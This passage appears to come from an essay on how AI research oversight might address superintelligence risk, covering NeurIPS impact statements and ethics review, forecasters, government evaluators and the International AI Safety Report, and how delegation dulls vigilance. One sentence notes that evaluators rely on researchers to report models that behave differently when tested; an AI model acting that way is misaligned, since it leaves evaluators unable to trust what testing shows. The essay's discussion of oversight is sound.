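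The poor quality of many statements suggests that a similar rule about superintelligence would achieve little. The obstacles that Do and colleagues found would all be greater for a danger that is more distant, has no past cases to learn from and arises from the work of thousands of people. If authors had an hour to write about loss of control, most would probably copy a paragraph from somebody who had studied it. But the statements don't show that AI researchers can't anticipate superintelligence, since nobody asked them to.

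The evidence better supports Russell's own proposal to make control part of designing the machine. Designers would then think about consequences before they build anything, as the supervisor did when rejecting the student's idea. But this is an inference from ordinary research projects, and it applies only to people whose designs might need controlling.

### Leaving it to specialists

Another possibility is to give the job to people who have time for it. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 papers in 2020. If the statement for each paper took an hour, that was more than 9,400 hours of work. The retreat that Russell had proposed for about a dozen researchers would have taken about 960 hours, even if it lasted two 40-hour weeks. The statements would have taken nearly ten times as much work, but an hour is too little time for anybody to get far.

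NeurIPS already divides the work on a small scale. Reviewers who see a possible ethical problem in a paper can refer the paper to a separate group of ethics reviewers, who describe the risks and suggest ways to reduce them. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to review up to five papers, mostly during two weeks in July. Only the main programme committee can reject a paper, and it rarely does so on ethical grounds. The ethics reviewers are more interested in the subject than the technical reviewers and usually know more about it. But a technical reviewer has to notice the problem first, and by then the authors have finished the research.

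Larger bodies can look beyond individual papers. Forecasting institutes run panels on the whole field, though their forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Government evaluators, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test what existing models can do and how they might cause harm. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, brings together the published evidence for governments. More than a hundred experts worked on its second edition, published in February 2026. A body like this could notice that many small improvements had together made a dangerous model affordable.

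All of these bodies need things that only AI researchers can supply. Evaluators need companies to give them access to models, and they need people like Coxon to tell them if models behave differently when someone is testing them. An international report that summarises research on loss of control depends on researchers to do that research. Forecasters need precise questions, and someone who doesn't understand how the systems work may ask about the wrong milestone. Researchers can provide all this without forecasting anything themselves, which should appeal to those who doubt their own foresight.

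Delegation also has a drawback, because people stop looking for problems when they believe that someone else is doing it. Several of the researchers whom Do and colleagues interviewed relied on their university's institutional review board, which approves studies involving human subjects. US rules forbid these boards to consider a project's effects on society at large, but one researcher believed that the board eliminated most of the foreseeable negative effects. Students assumed that their supervisors would spot problems, while several professors assumed that students were well prepared because most now take ethics courses.

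A researcher who knows that an institute is studying superintelligence could easily make the same mistake. The institute's staff may not hear about a project until its results are public. The supervisor who rejected the student's idea heard about it before work began, when it was still easy to drop.
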